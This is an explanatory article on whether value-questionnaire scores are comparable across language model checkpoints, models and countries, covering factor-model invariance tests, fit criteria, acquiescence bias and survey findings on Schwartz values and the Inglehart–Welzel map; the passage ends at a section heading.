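# Testing whether value measurements mean the same thing across models, checkpoints and languages

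## What makes two value scores comparable?

A test has measurement invariance when respondents at the same level of the quantity it measures give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Survey researchers check for it when they compare, say, the values of Germans and Japanese, because without it a gap between the two averages may come from the questions rather than from a difference in values. In the last few years, researchers have also given value questionnaires to language models and reported that one model is more secular than another, or that extra training made a model more caring. These comparisons depend on measurement invariance too.

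A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of such models into two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then adapts the network to follow instructions and behave as its developers want. Its methods include fine-tuning on examples written by people and training on human ratings of the model's replies. Developers save copies of the network during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint.

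Suppose a developer gives the same benevolence test to two checkpoints of a model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The test consists of items, which are single questions or statements. Each item here describes a person who cares about those close to them, and the model rates how much that person is like itself, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The value score, also called a scale score in textbooks, is the average rating over all the items and many repeated runs. It is 3.8 before fine-tuning and 4.4 after.

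The simplest explanation is that the model's values changed. Benevolence is a latent variable, which means researchers can't observe it directly and must infer it from answers that should reflect it. Ye and colleagues use such terms for language models only as names for systematic patterns in the output, without claiming anything about feelings behind them. Even in this limited sense, the model's benevolence may have increased.

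But the model may only have started to use the answer scale differently. If the fine-tuning rewarded agreeable replies, the benevolence score could rise simply because ratings rose on every item, including those about wealth and control over others. A tendency to choose certain answers regardless of the item's content is a response bias, and agreement is only one kind. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which LLaMA-30B answered 1,000 balanced multiple-choice questions and picked option A 34.6% of the time and option D 15.8%.

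Test designers counter a tendency to agree with every item by including reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates a low level of the latent variable. A reverse-keyed benevolence item might describe someone who leaves friends to look after themselves. The scorer flips the answers to these items before averaging, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 becomes a 2. If a test has equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed items, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 3, the midpoint. The bias no longer inflates the score, but the result can be mistaken for a moderate disposition. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that human averages on personality tests also lie near the middle (2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample), so a model that gives every item the same answer can score like a typical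 person.

The items may also measure a different quantity after fine-tuning. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave language models an item about someone for whom it is important "to take care of people he/she is close to". An early checkpoint's rating may reflect how people write about family and friends. After fine-tuning on thousands of customer-service conversations, the nearest thing to a close person in the training examples may be the user, and a higher rating may reflect helpfulness toward customers. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar problem with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law raises its average score, but it would be odd to call that a gain in general intelligence. They conclude that no one can simply assume measurement invariance between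 different language models.

The two averages alone cannot separate these explanations, and all three may contribute to the same 0.6 points.

### Schwartz's basic values

Didenko and colleagues count fourteen instruments for eliciting values or cultural orientation from language models. Three frameworks from research on people are each the basis for several of these instruments: Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, Shalom Schwartz's basic values, and the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Scores from one framework can't be translated into another, so they can only be compared within the same framework. Survey researchers have argued most about the comparability of scores on Schwartz's values and the Inglehart–Welzel map.

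*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes values as mental representations of the goals people need to meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive. The original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as stimulation and hedonism, are easy to pursue in a single action, while opposite values, such as stimulation and security, conflict. Because the circle is continuous, researchers can divide it more finely, and a later version of the theory has 19 values. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people one has frequent personal contact with, while universalism extends to all people and to nature. A language model has no acquaintances in the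 ordinary sense, which is one reason to be suspicious of the benevolence items in particular.

The usual instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which does not use the word "values". Its items are short portraits, like the one about taking care of close people, and respondents rate how similar the person described is to them. The current version has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Its six-point answer scale has two degrees of dissimilarity and four of similarity. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain that the scale needs finer steps on the similarity side because people tend to think it desirable to find values important.

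To score a value, the researcher averages the ratings of its items. Two scores are comparable only if their ratings were coded in the same direction. In the 21-item version that the European Social Survey has used, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", but GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends inverting the ratings before averaging. Inverting the ratings changes a benevolence score of 3.8 to 3.2.

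Every portrait describes someone who holds the value, so the questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, and a respondent who tends to agree scores high on everything. Value researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting the respondent's average over all the ratings from each value score. Rozen and colleagues did the same with language models, which had answered all 57 items in one session. Suppose the average over all 57 ratings in the benevolence example was 3.5 before fine-tuning and 4.1 after. The centred benevolence score is then 0.3 both times, so the apparent shift disappears.

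Centring removes only a uniform rise or fall in ratings. If fine-tuning makes a model use the ends of the scale more, a centred score of 0.3 can grow to 0.6 with no change in the overall average. Centred scores are also relative, so the score for one value can change when only the ratings of other values have changed. Suppose the benevolence ratings stay the same while the ratings of the six items about power fall from 3 to 1. The overall average drops by 12/57, or about 0.21, and the centred benevolence score rises by the same amount. The rise fairly reflects a change in priorities, since benevolence now ranks further above power, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model cares more about others than it used to.

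### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The second framework describes whole societies. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) places each country on two axes, using data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which repeatedly poll representative national samples. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, national pride, obedience, respect for authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (order, economic security, conformity) to self-expression values (participation, trust, tolerance, quality of life).

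Ten indicators determine a country's position. The question list *Inglehart's values* gives their wording. For example, respondents rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10, and say how proud they are of their nationality, whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified, and whether they have signed a petition. Two of the ten are indices that combine several answers, such as the qualities a respondent thinks children should learn at home.

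Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 individual responses. They first standardised each answer by subtracting the question's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers that capture as much of the variation as possible, to get two sets of weights, one per axis. Together, the two sums account for 39% of the variation. Finally, they rescaled each person's sums with fixed constants and averaged them by country.

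They placed five GPT models on the same map by asking each one the ten questions. They told each model to respond as "an average human being", and repeated the prompt in ten slightly different wordings for all but the oldest model. They standardised the models' answers with the human means and standard deviations and applied the human weights. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

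Those distances are meaningful only if an answer carries the same information from a model as from a person. That is hard to believe for some questions, such as how proud someone is of their nationality, because a language model has no nationality. AceGPT-7B, one of the models later tested in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), declined to answer that question. The prompt adds another doubt, because the coordinates may reflect a model's picture of the average person rather than its own leanings.

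*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), a more recent study, gives every question equal weight. It argues that people's and models' answers then go through identical calculations, so any discrepancy reflects the responses. Identical calculations do rule out one source of error, but they cannot show that the responses reflect the same thing in people and models. The calculations are also not always identical between studies. Nguyen and Ahmad derived their weights from 88 country averages instead of individual answers, then applied the same rescaling constants as Tao and colleagues, so a map unit in one paper may not equal a map unit in the other.

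### Three kinds of claim

How much comparability a researcher needs depends on the claim. The least demanding claim, that the same values exist in both conditions, requires the items to fall into the same groups. When comparing two checkpoints, for example, the benevolence items should group together in both sets of answers, as should the security items, and no benevolence item should group with the power items. In related work, Rozen and colleagues checked whether the correlations among the 19 values in a model's answers reproduce Schwartz's circle.

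A researcher may also claim that a value relates to other things in the same way in both conditions. Suppose a model plays a series of personas described in the prompt, and those with higher benevolence scores give away more money in a simulated donation task. The researcher can compare the strength of that link before and after fine-tuning only if one point on the scale stands for the same amount of benevolence both times. If a difference in benevolence that moved the earlier checkpoint's ratings by 1 point moves the fine-tuned checkpoint's by 1.5, each point now stands for a third less benevolence. The extra donation per point then looks a third smaller, although the giving has not changed.

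The claim that one condition scores higher than another, as in the move from 3.8 to 4.4, is the most demanding. The two scales must have points of equal size and also start from the same place. If fine-tuning adds 0.6 to every benevolence rating, however benevolent the persona, the link with donations doesn't change, but the whole rise in the average is an artefact. Statisticians call the three levels configural, metric and scalar invariance, and have a formal test for each. The claim that fine-tuning made a model more benevolent requires scalar invariance.

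### Repeatable answers

Scores can be reliable without being comparable. Reliability is the repeatability of answers across runs, wordings or items that measure the same value. A checkpoint that rates every item 5 gets a benevolence score of exactly 5.0 on every run, but we can't use that score to tell whether it is more benevolent than another checkpoint.

Studies of language models often do not even examine reliability. Didenko and colleagues found reliability statistics for only three of the fourteen instruments. Nguyen and Ahmad measured reliability on the ten map questions by repeating one prompt and by rewording it. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the combined variation from repeating and rewording exceeded the spread between the models. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave identical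 answers on every repeat, partly because Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at deterministic settings. Yet its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 across wordings, on a ten-point scale. Repeating one prompt can therefore make a score look much steadier than it is.

More reliable scores might still not be comparable, as surveys of people illustrate. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' positions correlate at 0.95 on the survival–self-expression axis, and at 0.92 on the other, from one survey wave to the next, which makes them about as stable as income per head. They also argue that attitudes tied to modernisation are less affected than most by translation problems and by differences in how groups answer an item. The correlations are not evidence for this claim. If people in one country took "most people can be trusted" to be about their neighbours in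 every wave, while everyone else thought of strangers, the correlation would be just as high.

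## How do the configural, metric and scalar tests work?

To test for invariance, researchers first need a model of how answers depend on the latent variable. The usual choice is the factor model. For a respondent in group g, it is

x = τ_g + Λ_g η + ε

Here x is the respondent's list of answers, one per item, and η (eta) is the respondent's level on the latent variable, such as benevolence. Λ_g (capital lambda) contains the loadings. An item's loading is how many points its expected answer rises when η rises by one unit. τ_g (tau) contains the intercepts, which are the expected answers when η is zero. The error term ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects an answer. The subscript g means the loadings and intercepts may differ between groups, such as countries, languages or checkpoints.

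Each item therefore has its own straight line, with the loading as its slope. If a benevolence item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.8, a respondent with η = 1 should rate it 4.8 on average. When a questionnaire covers several values, η becomes a list too, and Λ_g becomes a table with a row for each item and a column for each value.

Researchers estimate the loadings from the way answers vary together across respondents, so each group must contain many of them. In the examples below, a checkpoint plays several hundred personas and each persona counts as one respondent. (Whether that is the right way to count is a separate question.)

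For a whole group, the model implies two equations:

μ_g = τ_g + Λ_g κ_g

Σ_g = Λ_g ψ_g Λ_g′ + Θ_g

The first equation gives the items' means, μ_g, in terms of the group's latent mean, κ_g (kappa). The second equation gives Σ_g, the table of the items' variances and covariances, which depends on the variance of the latent variable, ψ_g (psi), and on the error variances in Θ_g (theta). The prime turns a column of loadings into a row. Researchers can calculate the left-hand sides directly from the answers, but they have to estimate everything on the right.

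Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, states the definition of invariance formally, crediting it to a 1989 paper by Gideon Mellenbergh. In the notation used here, it is

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. Once someone knows a persona's level of benevolence, learning which checkpoint played it should not help them predict its answers. The definition always concerns a particular grouping. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women and stop being so when the researcher also divides them by age.

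Researchers can't check the definition directly, because η is unobserved. Under the factor model, though, it requires the loadings, intercepts and error variances to be the same in every group, and researchers can estimate all of these. Jöreskog (1971), in *Simultaneous Factor Analysis in Several Populations*, supplied the method, now called multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher decides in advance which items belong to which latent variable, fits the model to all the groups at once, and forces chosen parameters to be equal across them. The 1970 report version lists loadings, factor variances and covariances, and error variances as the parameters a researcher can constrain, but not intercepts. Dag Sörbom added means to the method in 1974, which made the scalar test possible.

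### Adding the constraints one at a time

The configural test checks only whether the same items belong to the same latent variables in every group. The loadings and intercepts can differ. Suppose the benevolence items form one cluster before fine-tuning, but afterwards the items about helping rise and fall with the conformity items, while the items about loyalty to friends vary on their own. The original factor model would then fit the fine-tuned checkpoint badly, and the researcher should conclude that the items no longer measure a single value, benevolence. Passing the test doesn't yet justify any numerical comparison between groups, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) explain in their review, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*.

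The metric step sets each item's loading equal across groups. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, show why with an invented mathematics item that has an intercept of 0 in both the United States and Japan, but a loading of 1 in the United States and 0.5 in Japan. A score of 2 then stands for a latent level of 2 in an American pupil and 4 in a Japanese one. If a fine-tuned language model checkpoint rates a portrait 5 whichever persona it plays, that item's loading is close to zero. When loadings are equal, researchers can compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients across groups, such as the extra amount donated per unit of benevolence.

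The scalar step also requires equal intercepts. In another of Wu and colleagues' invented examples, both countries have a loading of 1, but the intercept is 2 in the United States and 4 in Japan. A score of 5 therefore means a latent level of 3 for the American pupil and 1 for the Japanese pupil. The typical sign of failure is an item whose mean has shifted much more or less than the other items' means would suggest. If the scalar step passes, researchers can compare latent means. If it fails, they can sometimes still compare them by exempting a few items from the requirement, but this does not correct a raw average, which still includes those items.

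Researchers have often stopped before the scalar test. Wu and colleagues cite a review from 2000 which found that 99% of invariance studies in applied psychology had tested the loadings, but only 12% had tested the intercepts. This matters because many comparisons fail the scalar test. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed ratings of scientists by 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The configural and metric models were acceptable, but the scalar model was not, although the original study had ranked the countries by their average scores.

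Some researchers add a fourth step, strict invariance, in which the error variances must also be equal. Meredith's definition requires this because it concerns the whole distribution of answers. Wu and colleagues agree with him, but Leitgöb and colleagues say that most applied studies omit the step because it has no direct consequences for comparing latent means or associations. The second view seems more useful for checkpoints, because if fine-tuning only makes answers less noisy, strict invariance fails even though the expected rating at each level of benevolence stays the same.

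The latent variable has no natural unit or zero, so the researcher has to choose them, often by fixing the first group's latent mean at 0 and its variance at 1. Only the items connect the second group to this scale. If the loadings are set equal across groups, the researcher can estimate the second group's variance on the scale, and if the intercepts are also set equal, the researcher can estimate its mean.

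### Judging the fit

Adding equality constraints can't improve a model's fit, so researchers test how much worse the fit gets. The classical measure is chi-square, the smallest achievable discrepancy between model and data multiplied by N − 1, where N is the number of respondents. If the constraints are true, the increase in chi-square from one step to the next follows a known distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely an increase at least that large would be.

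Multiplying by N − 1 makes the chi-square test too sensitive in large samples. With ten times as many respondents, the same discrepancy produces roughly ten times the chi-square, so a trivial difference between groups can become significant. This is a particular problem with language models, because a researcher can generate as many answers as the budget allows.

Most studies therefore also report indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on a baseline in which no two items are correlated, and its best possible value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the sample size and the model's degrees of freedom. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. Lower values are better for both RMSEA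 and SRMR. For the configural model, researchers commonly require a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, though some accept 0.90 and 0.08.

The metric and scalar steps need limits on how much the fit can worsen. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) examined 20 fit indices using simulated data for two groups and recommended three, of which the change in CFI became the most popular. Under their rule, a researcher rejects invariance if CFI falls by more than 0.01. Chen (2007) added a limit on the rise in RMSEA, which *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) gives as 0.01. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a validation of a children's dental questionnaire, instead allowed RMSEA to rise by 0.015, and SRMR by 0.030 at the metric step and 0.010 at the scalar step. For surveys of many countries, Rutkowski and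 Svetina (2014) proposed looser limits at the metric step, 0.020 for CFI and 0.030 for RMSEA, but kept limits of about 0.010 at the scalar step.

These numbers are conventions. Wu and colleagues point out that the sampling distributions of many fit indices are unknown, which rules out a formal significance test. Researchers instead simulate data with known faults and choose the cutoff that separates good models from bad ones, so the cutoff depends on which faults they simulate. Meade, Johnson and Braddy ran their own simulations in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* and favoured a CFI limit of 0.002, five times stricter than the usual one.

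The choice of criterion can decide whether a pair passes. Wu and colleagues compared seven countries' scores on a 1999 international mathematics test, taking the countries in 21 pairs. At the scalar step, all 21 pairs failed the chi-square difference test, but 19 passed if the only requirement was a CFI of at least 0.90. Seven passed the change-in-CFI rule, all of them between countries that Wu and colleagues had classed as culturally similar, such as Australia and Canada. For that pair, requiring equal intercepts raised chi-square by 16.03, above the critical value of 11.07, but left CFI unchanged to two decimal places.

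*Numeracy and COVID-19*, a cross-national study of how people handle numbers, reports a borderline result. Making the intercepts equal lowered CFI by 0.009 and raised RMSEA by 0.015. The CFI change passes Cheung and Rensvold's limit but fails the one from Meade and colleagues, and the RMSEA change passes a limit of 0.015 but fails a limit of 0.01. A report that a scale "showed scalar invariance" is therefore hard to interpret without the fit values and the limits used.

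### Ordered answers and differential item functioning

The factor model treats answers as continuous, but Schwartz's questionnaire offers only six options. The usual solution is to assume a continuous response x* behind each answer, with five thresholds that divide it into six categories. A persona answers 4 when its x* lies between the third and fourth thresholds. Thresholds can differ between groups. For example, fine-tuning might lower a checkpoint's threshold for answering "like me", which would raise its average rating without any change in x*.

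The thresholds change the order of testing. In the 2023 simulation study's procedure, the researcher starts with the configural model, then makes the thresholds equal, then the loadings, and finally the intercepts of x*. The latent means are comparable only after the last step.

Educational testers have their own tradition for the same problem, item response theory. They plot the probability of an answer against the latent variable and look for differential item functioning, which means that people at the same latent level answer an item differently depending on their group. The two approaches are closely related. Suppose the error in x* is normally distributed with variance θ, and write t for a threshold and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of an answer above t is then

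P = Φ((τ + λη − t) / √θ) = Φ(a(η − b)), with a = λ/√θ and b = (t − τ)/λ

The item's discrimination, a, is the steepness of the curve. Its difficulty, b, is the latent level at which half the respondents answer above the threshold. If only the intercept τ differs between groups, b differs but a does not. One curve is then shifted sideways from the other, and one group gives higher answers at every level of the latent variable. Testers call this uniform differential item functioning. If the loading λ differs, the curves differ in steepness and can cross, which is called nonuniform differential item functioning. One checkpoint might then give higher ratings than another when playing selfish personas and lower ratings when playing generous ones.

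Because a also depends on the error variance, unequal error variances can produce different curves even when the loadings are the same. Meredith states that, for items with two answer options, the curves are the same in every subpopulation only if the underlying continuous responses have strict invariance.

*Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) applied both approaches to mood ratings from Minnesota and China. In practice, the main difference between the two is that factor analysts usually test a whole scale at once, while item response researchers usually test item by item. Item-level results are often more useful for repairing a questionnaire.

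### Four items and two checkpoints

Suppose two checkpoints, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, each play 500 personas drawn from the same pool and rate four benevolence items. Fine-tuning has not changed benevolence, so the latent mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 at both checkpoints. The loadings are also the same. The table shows the items' mean ratings before fine-tuning and three ways fine-tuning might have changed them through the intercepts alone.

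| | Loading | Before | Only item 4 drifts | Drift proportional to loadings | All ratings rise by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Item 2 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Item 3 | 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Item 4 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Value score | | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

In the column where only item 4 drifts, training on customer-service conversations has raised that item's intercept from 4.2 to 5.0. The item describes someone who always helps when asked, and the fine-tuned checkpoint rates it 0.8 points higher at any given level of benevolence. The value score is the average of the four items, so it rises by 0.8/4 = 0.2. A real increase of one standard deviation in benevolence would raise the score by the average loading, 0.8, so the false shift looks like a real increase of a quarter of a standard deviation.

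The scalar test detects this easily. With equal intercepts, the model can explain a change in the item means only by a change in the latent mean, which moves every item in proportion to its loading. A least-squares fit puts that change at 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise the four items by 0.19, 0.24, 0.15 and 0.19. But three of them did not move, and the fourth rose by 0.8. If each item has an error variance of 0.5, CFI falls by about 0.15, far outside any of the limits.

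### Drifts that pass the tests

The error in the next column is larger, but the scalar test does not detect it. Each intercept rises by half its item's loading, so the four intercepts rise by 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The item means would rise by the same amounts if benevolence had risen by half a standard deviation.

The equation for the means explains why. Let the loadings Λ be the same in both groups, and let the second group's intercepts differ from the first's by a multiple c of the loadings, so that τ₂ = τ₁ + cΛ. Then

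μ₂ = τ₂ + Λκ₂ = τ₁ + cΛ + Λκ₂ = τ₁ + Λ(κ₂ + c)

The last expression describes a group with unchanged intercepts and a latent mean of κ₂ + c. The covariances can't distinguish the two accounts, because the intercepts do not appear in the equation for Σ_g. Both accounts fit the data equally well, however many personas the researcher adds. The scalar model assumes equal intercepts, so it always attributes the whole drift to the latent mean. In the example, it estimates that benevolence rose by 0.5 standard deviations when it did not rise.

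A general drift towards agreement is more likely to add a similar amount to every rating than to follow the loadings exactly. The last column shows this case, and the false rise in the score is again 0.4. If all the loadings were equal, the scalar test would miss the drift completely. Here they range from 0.6 to 1.0, so a little misfit remains. With error variances of 0.5, CFI falls by about 0.007, which passes the 0.01 rule. The chi-square difference should be around 13 with 500 personas per checkpoint, which is above the critical value of 7.8, but only around 5 with 100. Whether a researcher notices the drift therefore depends on the sample size and the choice of rule.

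Similarly, the metric test can't detect a change that multiplies every loading by the same factor. If fine-tuning multiplies every loading by 1.5, the covariances are the same as if the loadings had stayed fixed and the latent variance had been multiplied by 2.25. The metric model fits perfectly, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the personas now differ more in benevolence. Any comparison of donations per unit of benevolence is then wrong too.

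Meredith describes a less obvious bias that a test can have even when it satisfies scalar invariance. Every item partly reflects something specific to it. For example, a portrait of someone who looks after close relatives may reflect attitudes to family. If that specific part affects answers more strongly in one group, the item is biased, but the data can look the same as if people in that group differed more from one another in their attitudes to family.

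Reverse-keyed items help distinguish a drift towards agreement from a real change in the value, because their loadings are negative before the scorer flips them. A real rise in benevolence raises the ratings of ordinary items and lowers those of reverse-keyed ones, while a drift towards agreement raises both. If items 3 and 4 had loadings of −0.6 and −0.8, and every rating rose by 0.4 as before, the best-fitting change in the latent mean would be only 0.06 standard deviations and would explain almost none of the change in ratings. CFI would fall by at least 0.19 instead of 0.007. The value score would also stay the same after the scorer flipped items 3 and 4.

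*Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* confirms this pattern in a larger simulation. The two simulated groups had the same latent mean, but some members of one group tended to agree with everything. The scales had 12 or 24 items, with 250 or 1,000 respondents per group. When all the items were forward-keyed, the model fit well at every step, but it overestimated the latent mean of the agreeing group by 0.19 standard deviations when the tendency was weaker and 0.35 when it was stronger. On scales with equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items, the stronger tendency often pushed RMSEA above 0.10 and CFI below 0.90. The misfit appeared as early as the configural step, because differences in how much people agree create extra correlations between items.

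Such misfit can mislead in the other direction, since a researcher might decide that the groups understand the questions differently when they differ only in how readily they agree. In the simulation, adding a second latent variable for agreement, with a loading of 1 on every item, solved this problem for balanced scales. The model then fitted well and recovered the latent means with little bias. This did not work for the all-forward scales, where estimation often failed because nothing in the answers distinguished agreement from the value itself.

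Results from real surveys are less clear. In *Controlling acquiescence bias in measurement invariance tests*, Aichholzer (2015) analysed two balanced ten-item personality scales, one answered by 3,118 Germans and the other by 5,427 Americans, and compared people with different levels of education. Controlling for agreement had little effect on the level of invariance the scales reached. He concludes that invariance tests are not a suitable way to detect differences in agreement, even on balanced scales. A possible reason is that reverse-keyed items reveal a strong drift in agreement but can miss a weak one, since the fit in the simulation also often stayed good when agreement was weak.

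This is a problem for research on models' values. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agree with both an item and its opposite, and Schwartz's questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items to detect this. A drift towards agreement would still be visible in the full questionnaire, because all the latent means would rise together, including those of values that the theory places on opposite sides of the circle. A researcher who tested only the benevolence items would not see this pattern. Aichholzer describes another option, which is to add unrelated items solely to measure the tendency to agree. This makes the questionnaire much longer, but it works even when all the value items are forward-keyed.

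## How did survey researchers find that value scores were not comparable across countries?

When Ronald Inglehart published his first value index in the 1970s, few survey researchers thought to check for invariance, and the methods for doing so were only just appearing. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) says this is partly why researchers rarely tested the indices that Inglehart and Christian Welzel later developed. One exception was *Global attitude measurement* (1998), which examined the World Values Survey's postmaterialism scale. This scale measures whether people put free expression and a say in decisions ahead of economic and physical security. Sokolov counts the paper among the few early ones that found a lack of comparability. A much larger test became possible in 2002, when the European Social Survey began measuring Schwartz's values.

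### Schwartz's values in 20 countries

*Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) used data from the survey's first round, in which 39,596 people in 19 European countries and Israel rated the 21 portraits. The short questionnaire has two portraits for each value except universalism, which has three.

Davidov and colleagues first fitted the ten-value model in each country separately. Every item had a loading of at least 0.4 on the value it was meant to measure. But in every country, at least two pairs of values correlated so strongly that the software could not treat the values in each pair as separate latent variables. After merging such pairs, the researchers could distinguish five to eight values, depending on the country. Of the 61 pairs they merged, 59 were neighbours on Schwartz's circle, which places similar values next to each other, so the results were stronger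 evidence against the questionnaire than against the theory.

For the joint analysis of all 20 countries, the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven values. The benevolence and universalism portraits did not measure distinguishable values in these data, so an average of the two benevolence portraits would not be a separate measure of benevolence.

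The seven-value model passed the configural test with a CFI of 0.91, but only after Davidov and colleagues let four items reflect an additional value. They chose these changes partly by looking at where the model fit poorly, which made the test easier to pass because they used the same data to adjust the model and test it. Requiring equal loadings across countries left CFI at 0.91. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it to 0.82, a drop about nine times the usual limit. Davidov and colleagues rejected this scalar model, although its RMSEA of 0.02 would have been acceptable on its own. Their results allow researchers to compare how strongly security values are associated with attitudes to immigration in different countries, but not to rank all 20 countries by how much their people value security.

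Scores were easier to compare across smaller sets of countries. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues got an acceptable fit by letting five of the 21 intercepts differ between the countries. Spaniards then scored higher on security (by 0.91 points), power/achievement (0.42), universalism/benevolence (0.12) and conformity/tradition (0.10). Danes scored higher on hedonism (0.40) and self-direction (0.11), and there was no difference in stimulation.

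Spaniards score higher than Danes on both power/achievement and universalism/benevolence, which is odd because these values lie on opposite sides of the circle. This pattern would appear if Spaniards were more ready to answer "like me" in general. Weighted by number of items, the seven differences average about 0.17 in Spain's favour. Centring would subtract roughly that amount from each difference, so Danes would score slightly higher on the two values where Spain's lead is smallest. The difference in security is too large for centring to remove.

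The failure persisted beyond the first round. Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues later analysed 274,447 respondents from the 15 countries that took part in all of the survey's first six rounds, in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*. They grouped the values into four broad values and used a more lenient test that allows small differences between countries. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost all rounds. Self-transcendence, which includes benevolence, and conservation, which includes security, passed only in subsets of the countries.

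Researchers now compare language models with respondents to the same survey. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 of the survey's questions, including the 21 portraits, to ten commercial models and measured how close each model's answers came to those of 50,116 people. They cite the 2008 study as evidence of metric invariance. But comparing a model's closeness to Spaniards with its closeness to Danes also depends on the intercepts. If Spaniards choose "very much like me" more readily than Danes with the same values, a model that gives high ratings will appear closer to Spaniards than it should.

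### The World Values Survey

Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, tested the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map on data from 1981 to 2014. They found little evidence that either axis exists as a consistent orientation in people's answers. They also tested Welzel's proposed replacements, secular values and emancipative values (the desire to live free from domination). These looked more like real orientations, but they seemed comparable only among a few rich post-industrial democracies.

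Alemán and Woods could not fit the model to all 98 countries at once because the estimation did not converge, meaning that the software never settled on a set of parameter values. Rudnev reports the same problem with self-expression values in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* and blames the amount of non-invariance. But Sokolov notes that estimation often fails with so many groups, so the failure alone is weak evidence of non-invariance. Alemán and Woods grouped countries into cultural zones instead. For emancipative values, they reported results for only four of Welzel's ten zones, and three of those four contained a single country. They also had only eleven of the twelve items.

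Sokolov set out to fill these gaps. Welzel's index has four components with three items each:

- Autonomy: whether respondents want children to learn independence and imagination, and do not list obedience.
- Choice: whether respondents find divorce, abortion and homosexuality acceptable.
- Equality: whether respondents reject the idea that men should come first in education, jobs and political leadership.
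- Voice: whether respondents give priority to free speech and to people having more say in government and at work.

In the measurement model, one overall latent variable, emancipative values, influences the four components, and each component influences its three items. Sokolov fitted this model separately in each of the ten zones, using data from 2010 to 2014. In every zone, at least one item had a loading below 0.30, statistically indistinguishable from zero, or negative. To get estimates at all, he had to drop the free-speech item in five zones and the item about men's priority for scarce jobs in three. The index therefore fails at the configural step. Even the three zones with the most developed Western countries had different patterns of loadings.

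Some of this may be due to the method. Sokolov concedes in the supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* that ordinary factor analysis does not suit the voice items, for which respondents rank goals, or the autonomy items, for which they pick from a list of children's qualities. But equality, which uses ordinary agree–disagree statements, also failed. The supplement also cites a 2014 study that analysed the voice items with a method designed for rankings and still found them non-invariant across ten Western European countries.

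Only choice had high loadings in every zone. Sokolov concludes that it "may be validly measured and compared cross-nationally", but the results support only approximate comparability, in most survey waves. With three items and one latent variable, the configural model has enough free parameters to reproduce any set of correlations, so its perfect CFI of 1.000 is not evidence that the model fits. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI to 0.911, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.557, a much worse result than the one for Schwartz's values. Choice passed only a Bayesian test that allows small differences between groups. When Sokolov applied that test to individual countries, choice failed in one of six waves and gave a mixed result in another.

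Welzel and Inglehart argue in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that such tests are the wrong standard for their indices.

### Construct, method and item bias

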